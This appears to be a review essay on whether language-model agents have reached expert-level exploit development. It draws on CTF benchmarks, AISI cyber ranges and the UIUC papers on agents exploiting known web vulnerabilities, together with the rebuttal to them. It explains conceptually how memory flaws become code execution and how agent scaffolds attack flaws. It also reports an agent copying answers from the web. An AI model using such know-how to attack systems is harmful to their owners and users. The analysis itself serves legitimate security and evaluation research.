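# Language-model agents in vulnerability discovery and exploit development: have they reached expert depth?

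## What an exploit is, and what expert depth would mean

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its security rules forbid. An exploit is an input or a program that uses such a flaw to cause harm, most often by running the attacker's code on someone else's machine. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are specialised jobs. Software companies pay for both so they can fix their products before anyone breaks in. Spy agencies and criminals also pay for this work, which they use to break into systems.

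Since 2023 researchers have been giving this work to language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model on its own only produces text, so researchers add a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and repeated turns. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which can read source code, run commands, check the results and try again. Agents can clearly do some of the work, but people disagree about how deep their ability goes. Depth here means doing the hardest parts of exploit work, on real, protected software, at a specialist's standard. Doing many easier tasks quickly is a different ability, though it may matter as much in practice. Telling the two apart requires some idea of which parts are hard.

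### From a flaw to control of a machine

*AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) introduces its research with a flaw in iwconfig, a Linux program for setting up wireless networks. The program reserves 32 bytes of memory for the name of a network interface and copies in the name the user typed without checking its length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory. The return address, a number that marks where the processor continues after the current function finishes, is stored nearby. A long name made of random letters replaces that number with a meaningless one, and the program crashes. Such an input is a proof of concept, which shows that someone can trigger the flaw but gives them no control. An attacker who works out which bytes of the name overwrite the return address, and what number to put there, can make the processor run instructions of their choice. Because iwconfig runs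 with administrator's rights no matter who starts it, those instructions have the same rights.

The underlying problem is a lack of memory safety, the guarantee that a program only reads and writes memory that belongs to the data it is handling. C and C++ leave this to the programmer. Rust enforces it for ordinary code, but operating systems and browsers still contain millions of lines of C and C++. Many vulnerabilities don't involve memory, such as a login check that an attacker can skip, and exploiting them can take far fewer steps.

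In iwconfig, almost all the stages of exploit work happen in a single step. On a current phone they are separate, and Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gave an unusually frank account of how long each stage took on a Pixel 9.

Choosing a target requires knowing what an outsider can reach. The team picked a Dolby audio decoder because Android phones transcribe incoming audio messages before the owner touches them, so an attacker can exploit a flaw there without a click from the victim. Studying the ways into the decoder and setting up debugging tools took about three weeks. For the later part of the attack, the team used an analysis tool that had taken roughly four weeks to build to review a driver, which is software that operates a hardware component.

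Finding the flaws then took less than two days for the decoder and less than one for the driver. This stage requires reading code closely to notice what a programmer took for granted and which odd input would break that assumption. The industry also searches by fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. The inputs usually go in through a harness, a small entry point to the code under test. Testers pair fuzzing with sanitizers, extra checks in a test version of the program that stop it at the first bad memory access. A program with sanitizers on can't be used to practise exploits because it halts before an attack can develop, so for *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had to rebuild their targets without them. Fuzzing takes little effort, but it only covers code that somebody points it at. Project Zero thought fuzzing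 was unlikely to have caught the decoder flaw, and as far as they knew, nobody at Pixel was fuzzing that decoder.

Triggering a flaw means working backwards from the faulty line to find an input that passes every earlier check and reaches that line. This is trivial for iwconfig, but for a browser component that compiles web code while the page is running, it can require reasoning about what the compiler will do and when.

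Next the attacker has to turn the trigger into a primitive, a controlled ability such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. To do this, the attacker must know how the program lays out its data and arrange for the corrupted bytes to belong to something useful. On the heap, the region where a program keeps data of varying size and lifetime, the layout depends on what the program did beforehand. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test for AI agents that divides the path from flaw to full control into 16 graded steps, treats crashing a program and building primitives as separate capabilities that call on different skills in human experts.

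Mitigations are built-in protections that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. A stack canary is a secret value next to the return address. The program checks this value before returning, so it would detect the crude iwconfig overflow. Address randomisation moves code and data each time a program starts, so the attacker no longer knows which address to write and typically needs another primitive that leaks one. A sandbox confines a component so that complete control of it gives little access to anything else. Getting past several protections usually takes an exploit chain, in which the attacker combines several primitives or vulnerabilities.

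Project Zero estimated eight person-weeks for exploiting the decoder flaw and three weeks for a basic exploit of the driver. The work would have taken longer if the Pixel had restricted the requests the decoder could make to the operating system, and if address randomisation had been effective in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The team estimated that the restriction would have added at least a person-month and randomisation about six weeks, which together would have brought the total from eleven weeks to about twenty-one. They wrote that they might not have pursued the driver flaw if randomisation had worked. On Macs and iPhones, the compiler inserts an extra bounds check, which had so far stopped them altogether.

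The goal of an exploit is to run code, but one that does so once may still be a poor exploit. An exploit that depends on memory layout can work on one attempt and crash on the next, and on a real target the crash may alert the owner. In kernelCTF, a standing contest for Linux kernel exploits, Google set a base reward of $21,337 and added $10,000 if the exploit succeeded in 90% of runs. The rules also asked entrants to document, as separate steps, how the exploit triggers the bug, converts one primitive into another, arranges the heap, leaks information and takes control, which matches how practitioners divide the work.

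### What the work costs specialists

Time and price both depend on whether the flaw is new. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. An N-day, called a "one-day" in early papers, is one that they have disclosed or patched but that is still present on some systems. Someone who attacks an N-day doesn't have to find the flaw and can study the fix to understand it, but still has to build primitives and get past the mitigations. The attacker has to act within the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. In the Dolby case, according to Project Zero, the first fixes went to ChromeOS on September 18, 2025, but fixes did not reach Pixel phones until January 5, 2026.

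The best-known figures on exploit development come from the research institute RAND. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) examined 207 exploits from a single private research group, covering 2002 to 2016, and found that developers had finished over 70% of them within 31 days. Threatpost reported a median of 22 days and a maximum of two and a half years for the same study. Ablon warned that the results generalise only to similar datasets, and they are now old. Her data show that the group shifted from stack overflows (iwconfig's kind) to heap overflows after new mitigations arrived around 2007, and protections have multiplied since. For a current phone or browser, Project Zero's eleven weeks of exploitation seems a better guide than 22 days.

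Even so, the times in both sources are strikingly short. Project Zero's researchers were surprised by how little investment their chain took. An agent that produces an exploit in a weekend has therefore not compressed years of expert work. Few people have been able to develop such exploits at all, and prices reflect that scarcity better than development times do.

Google publishes its rewards for exploits, which rise with each stage of an attack. For kvmCTF, a contest to break out of a virtual machine into its host computer, SecurityWeek listed launch rewards of up to $20,000 for crashing the host, $50,000 for reading memory at will, $100,000 for writing it at will and $250,000 for a full escape. The range is wider for Chrome. SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in the browser was $500, with multipliers for severity, while a chain of exploits that takes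 over the whole browser could earn up to $250,000. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that the top reward is for a zero-click attack that compromises the phone's security chip and persists there. Without persistence, the maximum is half as much.

Research on AI agents repeatedly cites the reward Google pays for a working exploit of V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript in Chrome. V8 has its own sandbox around the memory where scripts keep their objects. Google's *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023) announced v8CTF, a contest that pays for working V8 exploits even when the entrant did not discover the vulnerability. It is based on capture the flag (CTF), a hacking contest in which solving a prepared challenge reveals a secret string, but its target is the deployed version of V8. Lee and Brumley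 put the reward at $10,000 for the first working exploit of a given flaw. Anyone who also found the flaw could claim up to $180,000 more under Chrome's ordinary reward programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*.

Rewards are a rough measure of difficulty. The advertised sums are mostly ceilings, and they reflect what the result is worth to the buyer as well as the labour. Actual payouts are lower. At the 2025 Berlin event of Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers demonstrate attacks in front of judges, the organisers paid $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days, or about $38,500 each (Zero Day Initiative, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, 2026). But the five-hundredfold difference between the base price of a Chrome flaw and the top price of a Chrome chain is too large for these caveats to explain, and it suggests that most of the value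 comes from the work done after someone has found the bug.

### Automation before language models

Computers were writing exploits well before language models could. AEG (automatic exploit generation) found flaws in a program and wrote exploits for them. Avgerinos and colleagues ran it on 14 open-source projects and obtained 16 exploits, two of them for zero-days. They treated the task as a problem in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish properties of programs. AEG ran the program on symbols that stood for any possible input and collected the conditions under which execution would reach an unsafe state. It then added the condition that the return address must point to the attacker's code, and used a solver to look for an input that met all the conditions.

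This works well for iwconfig, where a single input both triggers the flaw and seizes control. However, AEG needed the source code and did not consider whether the operating system's defences would have stopped the exploit. Mayhem (2012), from the same university, analysed compiled programs without their source code, but it too looked for flaws that lead directly to control of the next instruction. The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Teams entered machines that attacked and repaired software with no human help during the match. The organisers supplied target programs made for the contest, on a pared-down operating system, so the machines were never tested on a browser or a phone. A speaker at the 2015 hack.lu security conference had already grouped AEG, Mayhem and the Grand Challenge under the heading "restricted models".

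Later researchers agreed that the earlier results depended largely on the restrictions. Heelan's *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* describes exploit generation before 2016 as mostly one-shot attacks on stack overflows, in software such as file parsers and network services. He thought those systems' designs were unlikely to extend to more complex flaws or protected targets. Wang and colleagues similarly complain that automated exploit generation often assumes a particular class of flaw, a fixed primitive, a known heap layout or disabled defences.

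A language-model agent does not need these assumptions built in. It can read documentation, use a debugger and change its plan. But it lacks the solver's main advantage, a guarantee that any answer satisfies the stated conditions. Its output can describe an exploit as working when it does not, so the reliability of a reported success depends on how the experimenters check it.

### Two readings, and five questions

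The results since 2023 can be read in two ways. The first is that general-purpose models have reached expert depth and now do work that used to require the kind of person who earns the larger rewards described above. The second is that models have made routine work faster. On this view, they read code quickly and try familiar techniques against many targets, while people still make the difficult decisions or experimenters have removed the difficulty in advance. Google forecasts that attackers will use AI to speed up reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery and exploit development, which is consistent with the second view.

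The same facts often fit both. In 2026 Google ended its bonuses for Chrome flaws that give arbitrary memory access or code execution in the process that displays web pages, following what SecurityWeek called a surge in AI-driven submissions. That could mean agents had started to reach stages that used to distinguish specialists. It could equally mean they were producing large numbers of easier findings, and Help Net Security quotes Google as now favouring categories "that remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find". Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome chain of five vulnerabilities that took a security team three months of part-time work with Gemini, Claude and Codex and earned $117,000. The team credits AI with a large share of the work and with speeding up nearly every stage. A five-flaw Chrome chain is specialist work, but the people steering the models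 were specialists, so their account does not show what a novice could have done with the same tools.

The difference matters most for who can attack. Faster routine work lets existing attackers do more, which already endangers anyone slow to patch. Expert depth would let people without the skill attack targets that have so far been safe from them. Five questions can help readers judge which of the two a given result supports.

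1. How far did the agent get? A crash, a primitive inside a sandbox and code running outside it are very different achievements, and Lee and Brumley object that existing tests of language models count a crash as a successful exploit.

2. Were the mitigations on? Project Zero's estimates show that two protections can nearly double the work, or make a skilled team give up. An exploit against a program with its defences off may be closer to iwconfig than to a phone.

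3. What did the agent know at the start? It may have had only the source code, or a published description, or the patch, or an input that already crashes the program. Each of these hands it one or more stages for free.

4. Was the work original and reliable? A model may have seen a public exploit for the same flaw in its training data, in which case success could be recall. And one lucky run out of many would not satisfy kernelCTF's 90% standard, though an attacker who can retry cheaply may not care.

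5. What did people do for it? Somebody may have chosen the target, built the scaffold, suggested a way round an obstacle or picked the one good result out of a hundred. Project Zero needed weeks of preparation before the days in which they found their flaws, and an agent that starts after such preparation has joined at the quick part.

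## Capture-the-flag contests as a measure, 2023 to 2026

Researchers testing agents in 2023 could readily use capture-the-flag challenges. Organisers had published hundreds of old ones, a program can mark the answers, and people had already attempted the same tasks in timed contests. The hacker conference DEF CON held the first contest in 1993. In the usual format, a team chooses from a set of separate challenges, each of which hides a flag.

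*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical challenge from a contest in Hong Kong. The player gets the address of a server and a copy of the source code for its login page, with a dummy flag in place of the real one on the server. The code reveals a username and password, and its check on one-time passwords accepts a value of the wrong type as correct. A player who spots both flaws can log in and read the flag. Scoring consists of comparing the submitted flag with the real one, so an agent gets no credit for a persuasive account of an attack that doesn't work.

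Most contests sort their challenges into the same six categories. Web challenges involve flawed sites like this one. In cryptography, players recover a secret from badly designed or misused encryption. In reverse engineering, they work out what a compiled program does without its source code, and in forensics, they extract hidden data from files or network recordings. "Pwn" is the players' name for binary exploitation, which means taking control of a running program, often through a memory flaw. The sixth category is miscellaneous. Only pwn closely resembles the exploit work on phones and browsers described above, and its difficulty depends on which mitigations the challenge's author leaves on. In the largest of the three benchmarks below, 39 of the 200 challenges are pwn, so an overall score mostly measures other skills.

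### Three benchmarks and their scores

John Yang and colleagues introduced the first widely used set, InterCode-CTF, in *InterCode* (2023). Its 100 challenges come from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students, and Zhang and colleagues note that its creators took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each one. It soon stopped being a useful test of leading models. For *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), the research group Palisade Research gave agents ordinary tools, a planning step and several attempts. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (2026), by Shapira, a security researcher and CTF player, reports that these agents solved 81 of the 85 usable challenges. InterCode-CTF is still used to test small models that run on a user's own hardware, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

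*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) moved on to university-level material, using 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual contest. Five models each had five attempts at every challenge, and one success counted as a solve. GPT-4 did best, solving 10 of the 200 by the count in *CyberEvolver* (2026), while Mixtral and LLaMA solved none.

Shao and colleagues also placed the models on the original scoreboards. Claude 3 would have scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the median team's 1,321, but zero in both rounds of 2023. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2023 contest took place after the model's training data ended, which suggests that it reproduced 2022 solutions from that data. But a challenge is worth up to 500 points, so the 2022 score could have come from as few as three solves, and luck is also a reasonable explanation.

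Scores on the same 200 challenges were far higher by April 2026. Shapira reports a comparison of ten models, *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 118 (59%), Gemini 3 Pro 104 (52%), and GPT-5.2 only 27 in the same scaffold. Moving Gemini 3 Pro from a plain Linux system to one stocked with security tools added 9.5 percentage points to its score. The scores therefore depend on the setup as well as the model, and a different setup might change the ranking.

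Cybench was meant to have more room to measure stronger agents. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 professional-level challenges from four contests held between 2022 and 2024, and graded each by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In the 2024 tests without hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the challenges with a single attempt at each. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes.

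In 2026 Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of Cybench on a single attempt and 97.0% within ten attempts, Shapira writes. Meta now uses Cybench as a preliminary check before more realistic tests. Part of the improvement over the 2024 agents comes from looser limits. Those agents could take 15 actions and retained only the last three exchanges, whereas Meta's agent kept improving as its output limit approached a million tokens (word fragments). But the higher output limit can't explain most of the gain, because the median solve used only about 20,000 tokens.

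Researchers also run Cybench in different ways. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 of the challenges and averages three runs. The benchmark's site warns that some listed results cover only 35 challenges and that an earlier fault leaked answers. Weaker models still score low on Cybench. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 17% to 27% for four models, even with ten attempts per challenge.

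InterCode-CTF is thus saturated, and Cybench is very nearly saturated for the strongest models. NYU CTF Bench still had room for higher scores in April 2026, though Opus 4.5 already had a successor by then.

### What a first solve time measures

Robust CBC, the Cybench challenge with the longest first solve time, went unsolved for almost 25 hours. This is good evidence that the people in that contest found it hard, but much weaker evidence of how much work the solution takes. Teams in a long contest sleep and spread their members over many challenges, so the solution could have taken five hours of work, or fifty if several people worked on it together. The first solve time also depends on the fastest team, and a stronger field might have halved it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that times from different contests are difficult to compare.

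An agent's failure on such a challenge is also ambiguous. In one run on Robust CBC, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never connected to the server, so its score of zero did not measure its skill at cryptography. The same model found the server when it had a terminal that let it interrupt slow commands. It still didn't get the flag, and no model could carry out the attack even after hints named the technique.

In 2024, first solve time ranked challenges well by their difficulty for agents. Agents solved, at least once, 73% of the challenges with first solve times of 11 minutes or less, and none with longer times. Difficulty ratings have since matched agents' results less closely, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that some models did better on challenges labelled hard than on those labelled medium.

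In judging depth, though, the kind of difficulty matters more than the amount. Robust CBC took people a long time because it requires combining several cryptographic insights. It doesn't involve arranging a heap or defeating address randomisation. An agent that solved it would have shown impressive mathematical reasoning, but its ability to build a browser exploit would still need a separate test.

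### Agents on live scoreboards

A live contest uses new challenges, so no published solution exists when the agents start. Palisade Research entered agents in these contests partly because it believed laboratory studies often underestimate models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), its paper, argues that one research team rarely finds the best way to use a model and that rival teams competing for a high rank should come closer.

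The first of its two events, in March 2025, had 20 challenges, mostly cryptography and reverse engineering. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of them. The best agent, CAI, came 20th out of 403 registered teams, though only 158 of those teams solved any challenges. Palisade estimated from the results that agents could reliably solve challenges that take the median human participant up to about an hour.

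The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger and more varied, with 62 challenges and 8,129 teams. CAI finished 859th, and the other agents solved between two and five challenges each. Shapira treats the contrast as a sign that agents struggle outside a narrow set of categories. The other agents' results support him, but CAI's rank is weaker evidence than it seems. *CAI* (2025) reports that the agent was in 22nd place after three hours, when its developers switched it off and the human teams carried on.

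By 2026 agents were clearly affecting contest results. At BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest of easy to medium difficulty, 16 of the 688 teams solved every challenge that year, whereas in 2025 only the winners had come close. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a first-hand account by a player who came fifth in 2025 working alone and estimated that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without a model. He says that the top ten teams had automated the whole process, and that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex could solve every challenge except a few that required searching public sources about people or places. The challenges they could solve included binary-exploitation problems that he thought would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier. Because so many teams tied, speed decided the winner, and the winning team ran several models in parallel on each challenge.

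Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe a similar result at Insomni'hack, where the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The three left unsolved were an eight-gigabyte challenge that organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and a challenge that required persuading the organisers in person. The depth of the exploitation does not seem to be why any of them went unsolved.

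People remained ahead at the most difficult events, at least in 2025. Cunningham and Lybrand (2025) report in *INI Students and Alumni Propel Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team To Fourth Consecutive Win* that a human team led by the university's students and alumni won the DEF CON finals that August for the fourth year running. According to Include Security, players solved two of the challenges there with major help from models, but models were not much use for the rest. By that December, models could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another contest for elite teams, without help. But Include Security wrote in April 2026 that agents on their own could not solve most challenges at contests of this level. Members of a semi-retired top team told the company that agents still have trouble with work deep inside large, badly documented software, or in areas with few published solutions.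 Much real exploit development involves work of this kind.

Hack The Box, a company that runs CTFs, compared 120 human teams that used AI with 958 that did not. The teams using AI had a solve rate 3.2 times as high. Shapira reports that the ratio fell to 1.7 among the top 5% of teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but the smaller gap among top teams is what one would expect if models mainly supply skills that strong players already have.

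Agents have also competed in defence contests. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated team, with up to 32 agents, came seventh out of 11 in a collegiate competition against teams of eight students.

Now that players use agents in contests, the first solve time of a new challenge may no longer be a human time. Some organisers have responded by banning language models. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts LakeCTF, held the 2026 final in person and did not allow them (EPFL, 2026). Such contests may become the only source of new human baselines.

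### Time horizons and a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of hacking tasks, similar to CTF challenges, and measures their length in expert working time instead of contest time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. AISI uses a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths to calculate its time horizon, the length of task the model should complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

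AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, a figure that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicised. By February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8, and the later rate by nearly 6. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out.

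AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends. The margin is hard to measure because the suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth after AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

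AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the agent starts with a foothold in a small corporate network and must complete 32 steps to take over the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks a larger token budget would have raised the scores.

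Success here depends more on persistence than on exploit writing. AISI describes its narrow tasks as tests of specific skills and its ranges as tests of whether a model can sustain planning and execution over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, finishing 60% of the time would require a success rate of about 98.4% per step, while a rate of 96.3% would yield only 30%. A model could therefore double its completion rate by becoming slightly more reliable at steps it can already do, without becoming able to do anything harder. Real agents can retry, so the true figures will differ, but the same reasoning applies to any long chain of moderately difficult steps. The networks also had no active defenders, so an agent that made noisy mistakes lost only time.

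### How far a flag is evidence of depth

Old benchmarks are weaker measures because their solutions are on the internet. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tested how much this matters by running the same agents on NYU CTF Bench and in five live contests. The success rate was 14.4% on the benchmark and 6.3% live. When they gave one agent web search, its benchmark score almost doubled, to 24.07%, because it was finding answers online. Its logs showed 63 cases in which it had copied a flag from a public source, and once it installed a software package that contained every answer. Scoring by string comparison can't detect this, because it checks only whether the flag is correct.

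The live contests may have been harder than the benchmark, and Lee and colleagues used models that were old by 2026, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recall of particular answers can't explain the clean sweeps at BSidesSF, because the challenges were new, but recall of techniques might. Players publish detailed explanations after each contest, and Include Security observes that an easy challenge is likely to be a small variation on something seen before. Recognising a known pattern in unfamiliar code is useful and a large part of what junior specialists do, but work on a protected phone or browser also requires techniques that nobody has written up.

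Unlike a vulnerability researcher, a CTF player also starts out knowing that someone has confirmed an exploitable flaw and that the files provided are the relevant ones. The target is often a single program or a site with a few pages, whereas a real product can run to millions of lines of code. CTF players don't need anything like Project Zero's three weeks of preparation on the Pixel, and they don't have to decide whether to abandon a flaw that may prove unexploitable.

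Even within these limits, finding the flaw can be the bottleneck. Shapira describes a 2026 study, *Autonomous LLM Agents and CTFs: A Second Look*, in which the best agents solved 19 of 30 new web challenges. The planning component identified the right vulnerability in 23 challenges, and only four of those failed later. The other seven went unsolved because no agent recognised the flaw. The agents had particular trouble with flaws in an application's business logic, because finding them requires understanding what the site is supposed to do.

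The pwn category is the most relevant evidence for exploit development, but the sources disagree about it. In the April 2026 comparison on NYU CTF Bench, pwn was consistently the hardest category. Macaulay and colleagues, who followed live contests in the 2025–26 season, conclude that agents took longest to start solving pwn challenges but then improved fastest on them, once scaffolds let models operate a debugger and correct a wrong first guess. Both could be right, because the comparison's best model was Opus 4.5, while players at BSidesSF were already using Opus 4.6, and BSidesSF's challenges are not especially hard. It seems that by spring 2026 agents could do easy and intermediate binary exploitation, which they mostly couldn't in 2024.

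Even a hard pwn challenge differs from a browser or a phone. Its author chooses which mitigations to leave on and ensures that they can be bypassed. The player can usually crash the target and try again, and the exploit has to work only once, whereas kernelCTF rewards 90% reliability. ExploitGym later used flaws in real software but kept the flag as its check on success.

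## Known web vulnerabilities attacked from their descriptions, 2024 to 2025

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign moved from contest challenges to flaws in real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, they gave an agent the public descriptions of 15 published vulnerabilities and reported that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of them.

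Fourteen of the 15 vulnerabilities came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw a number and a short description. The other was ACIDRain, a timing attack on the databases behind online shops. Attackers had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers included only flaws that they could reproduce in open-source software.

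Most of the 15 vulnerabilities were common web flaws. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. SQL injection lets an attacker pass commands to a site's database through an input such as a login form. Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. The set also included a flaw in Astropy, a Python package for astronomers, and one in runc, which runs programs in isolated containers. None of the 15 involved memory corruption, so the agent never had to arrange heap memory or bypass address randomisation.

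### Thirteen of 15, and one of 15

The agent consisted of a model and 91 lines of code. It worked in a loop called ReAct, in which the model writes down its reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. It could browse websites, use a terminal, search the web, edit files and run code. The researchers used a prompt to encourage it to be creative and not give up. They gave it five attempts at each vulnerability, counted it as successful if any attempt worked, and checked the results by hand.

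GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, which is the reported 87%. Its success rate per attempt was 40%, or 30 of 75 runs. It failed on Iris, a web application that the agent could not navigate because the menus depend on JavaScript, and on Hertzbeat, where the detailed description was in Chinese and the prompt in English. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the flaws. Two standard vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, but this comparison is weak because the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws and acknowledge that the scanners cannot exploit flaws autonomously.

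Much of the agent's effort went into operating the websites. In one successful attack on a WordPress plugin, the agent used 70 of its 100 steps to navigate the site. ACIDRain required more skill, because the agent had to place a test order, record how the shop processed it and write a program that exploited the timing flaw.

When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified the right vulnerability in five cases but failed to exploit four of them. The paper also reports that the agent found 55.6% of the flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended. There were 11 such flaws and the agent found only five flaws in total, so the share could be at most 45.5%. The reported figure would fit five out of nine.

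With only 15 cases, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is 62% to 96% for 13 of 15 and 1% to 30% for one of 15. The intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the drop. But the method assumes a random sample, and the researchers chose flaws that they could reproduce, which probably favours simple ones. Two of the 15 also share a single CVE number.

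The cost comparison with human labour is rougher still. A run cost $3.52 on average, which comes to $8.80 per exploit at a 40% success rate. Fang and colleagues put the human cost at $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour, but they didn't time anyone. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that setting up one vulnerable web application and reproducing its exploit took 5 to 24 hours, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at the same rate. Someone copying a published exploit, though, may need only minutes. The $8.80 also applies only when the agent has the vulnerability's description. Without it, the agent succeeded in between one and five of 75 runs, so an exploit would have cost $53 to $264 if each run cost about the same.

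### Could the agent have looked up the answers?

Security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal the same month, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He pointed out that the agent could search the web, and he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to them. For one flaw, in the ticketing system alf.io, the exploit appeared to just request a single web address and read a secret key in the reply. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was working as "an intelligent scanner and crawler" that combined existing material, and that the paper did not show it writing its own exploit.

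Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of those 11 (82%), so it can't have relied on memory for most of its successes. This is the paper's main safeguard, but it doesn't resolve his objection, because a knowledge cutoff limits only what a model learned in training, and an agent with web search can read pages published later.

A run with web search switched off would have tested the objection directly, but the paper reports none. The researchers did not publish the agent's logs, so outsiders cannot check them for copied exploits. They also withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request, offering it only to people who asked. Rohlf's own evidence is also limited to one flaw, apparently tested without the agent's tools or repeated attempts. He gave GPT-4 only the flaw's description, and it failed because the description left out a detail that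 the public proofs of concept include.

Two of the paper's results help narrow the possibilities. Without descriptions, the agent identified five flaws but exploited only one. If it had been writing exploits from its own understanding, it should have exploited more of the flaws it identified. A description gives the agent technical detail but also the exact terms to search for, so this result fits Rohlf's account. Nine other models, in the same scaffold and with the same web search, exploited nothing, so access to public exploits was not enough and GPT-4 must have added something. Fang and colleagues thought the weaker models were much worse at using tools.

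Many of the 13 successes were probably adaptations of published exploits, though nobody outside the group can say how many. An attacker would use a search engine too, so the result is still relevant to anyone who is slow to patch. But running a known exploit against a particular installation is among the least specialised parts of the work.

### Teams of agents without the description

The group tried to remove both aids in its next study, first released in June 2024. The published version, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, EACL 2026), reports tests on 14 web flaws that all became public after GPT-4's stated cutoff. The researchers gave the agents no descriptions and checked that they did not search for the flaws online. The maintainers already knew about all 14, so the "zero-days" of the title were N-days with the description hidden.

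The system, HPTSA, divides the work among several agents. A planner explores the site and decides which pages to focus on. A manager then chooses among six other agents: four that each specialise in one type of web flaw, one that operates the ZAP scanner and one generalist. The manager can also rerun an agent with better instructions based on earlier attempts. The researchers gave each specialist five or six documents about its type of flaw, and supplied login details where an attack required them.

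HPTSA with GPT-4 exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, which corresponds to six of the 14 (95% interval 21% to 67%), and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions had half HPTSA's success rate over five attempts and less than a quarter of its success rate per attempt. HPTSA exploited nothing when it ran on either of two open-source models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers also removed parts of the system in turn. Removing the planner and manager, so that specialists were called at random, reduced the success rate per attempt by a factor of 13, the most of any removal. Removing the documents roughly halved it. The researchers also tried o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and found no improvement.

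In a run against the website builder flusity, the extra structure led the cross-site scripting specialist to apply the same standard technique in more places. On its first attempt, the specialist logged in, listed some ideas and stopped. On its second, it found a scripting flaw, but not the one in the CVE list. On its third, it explored more of the menus and exploited the listed flaw.

HPTSA failed where the vulnerable page was hard to find. One of its failures was the alf.io flaw, which was also among the original 15 and which GPT-4 had exploited when given the description. By Rohlf's account the exploit needs only one request, so almost all the difficulty lay in finding the address to send it to. No page on the site mentioned that address, and HPTSA, working without the description, never found it.

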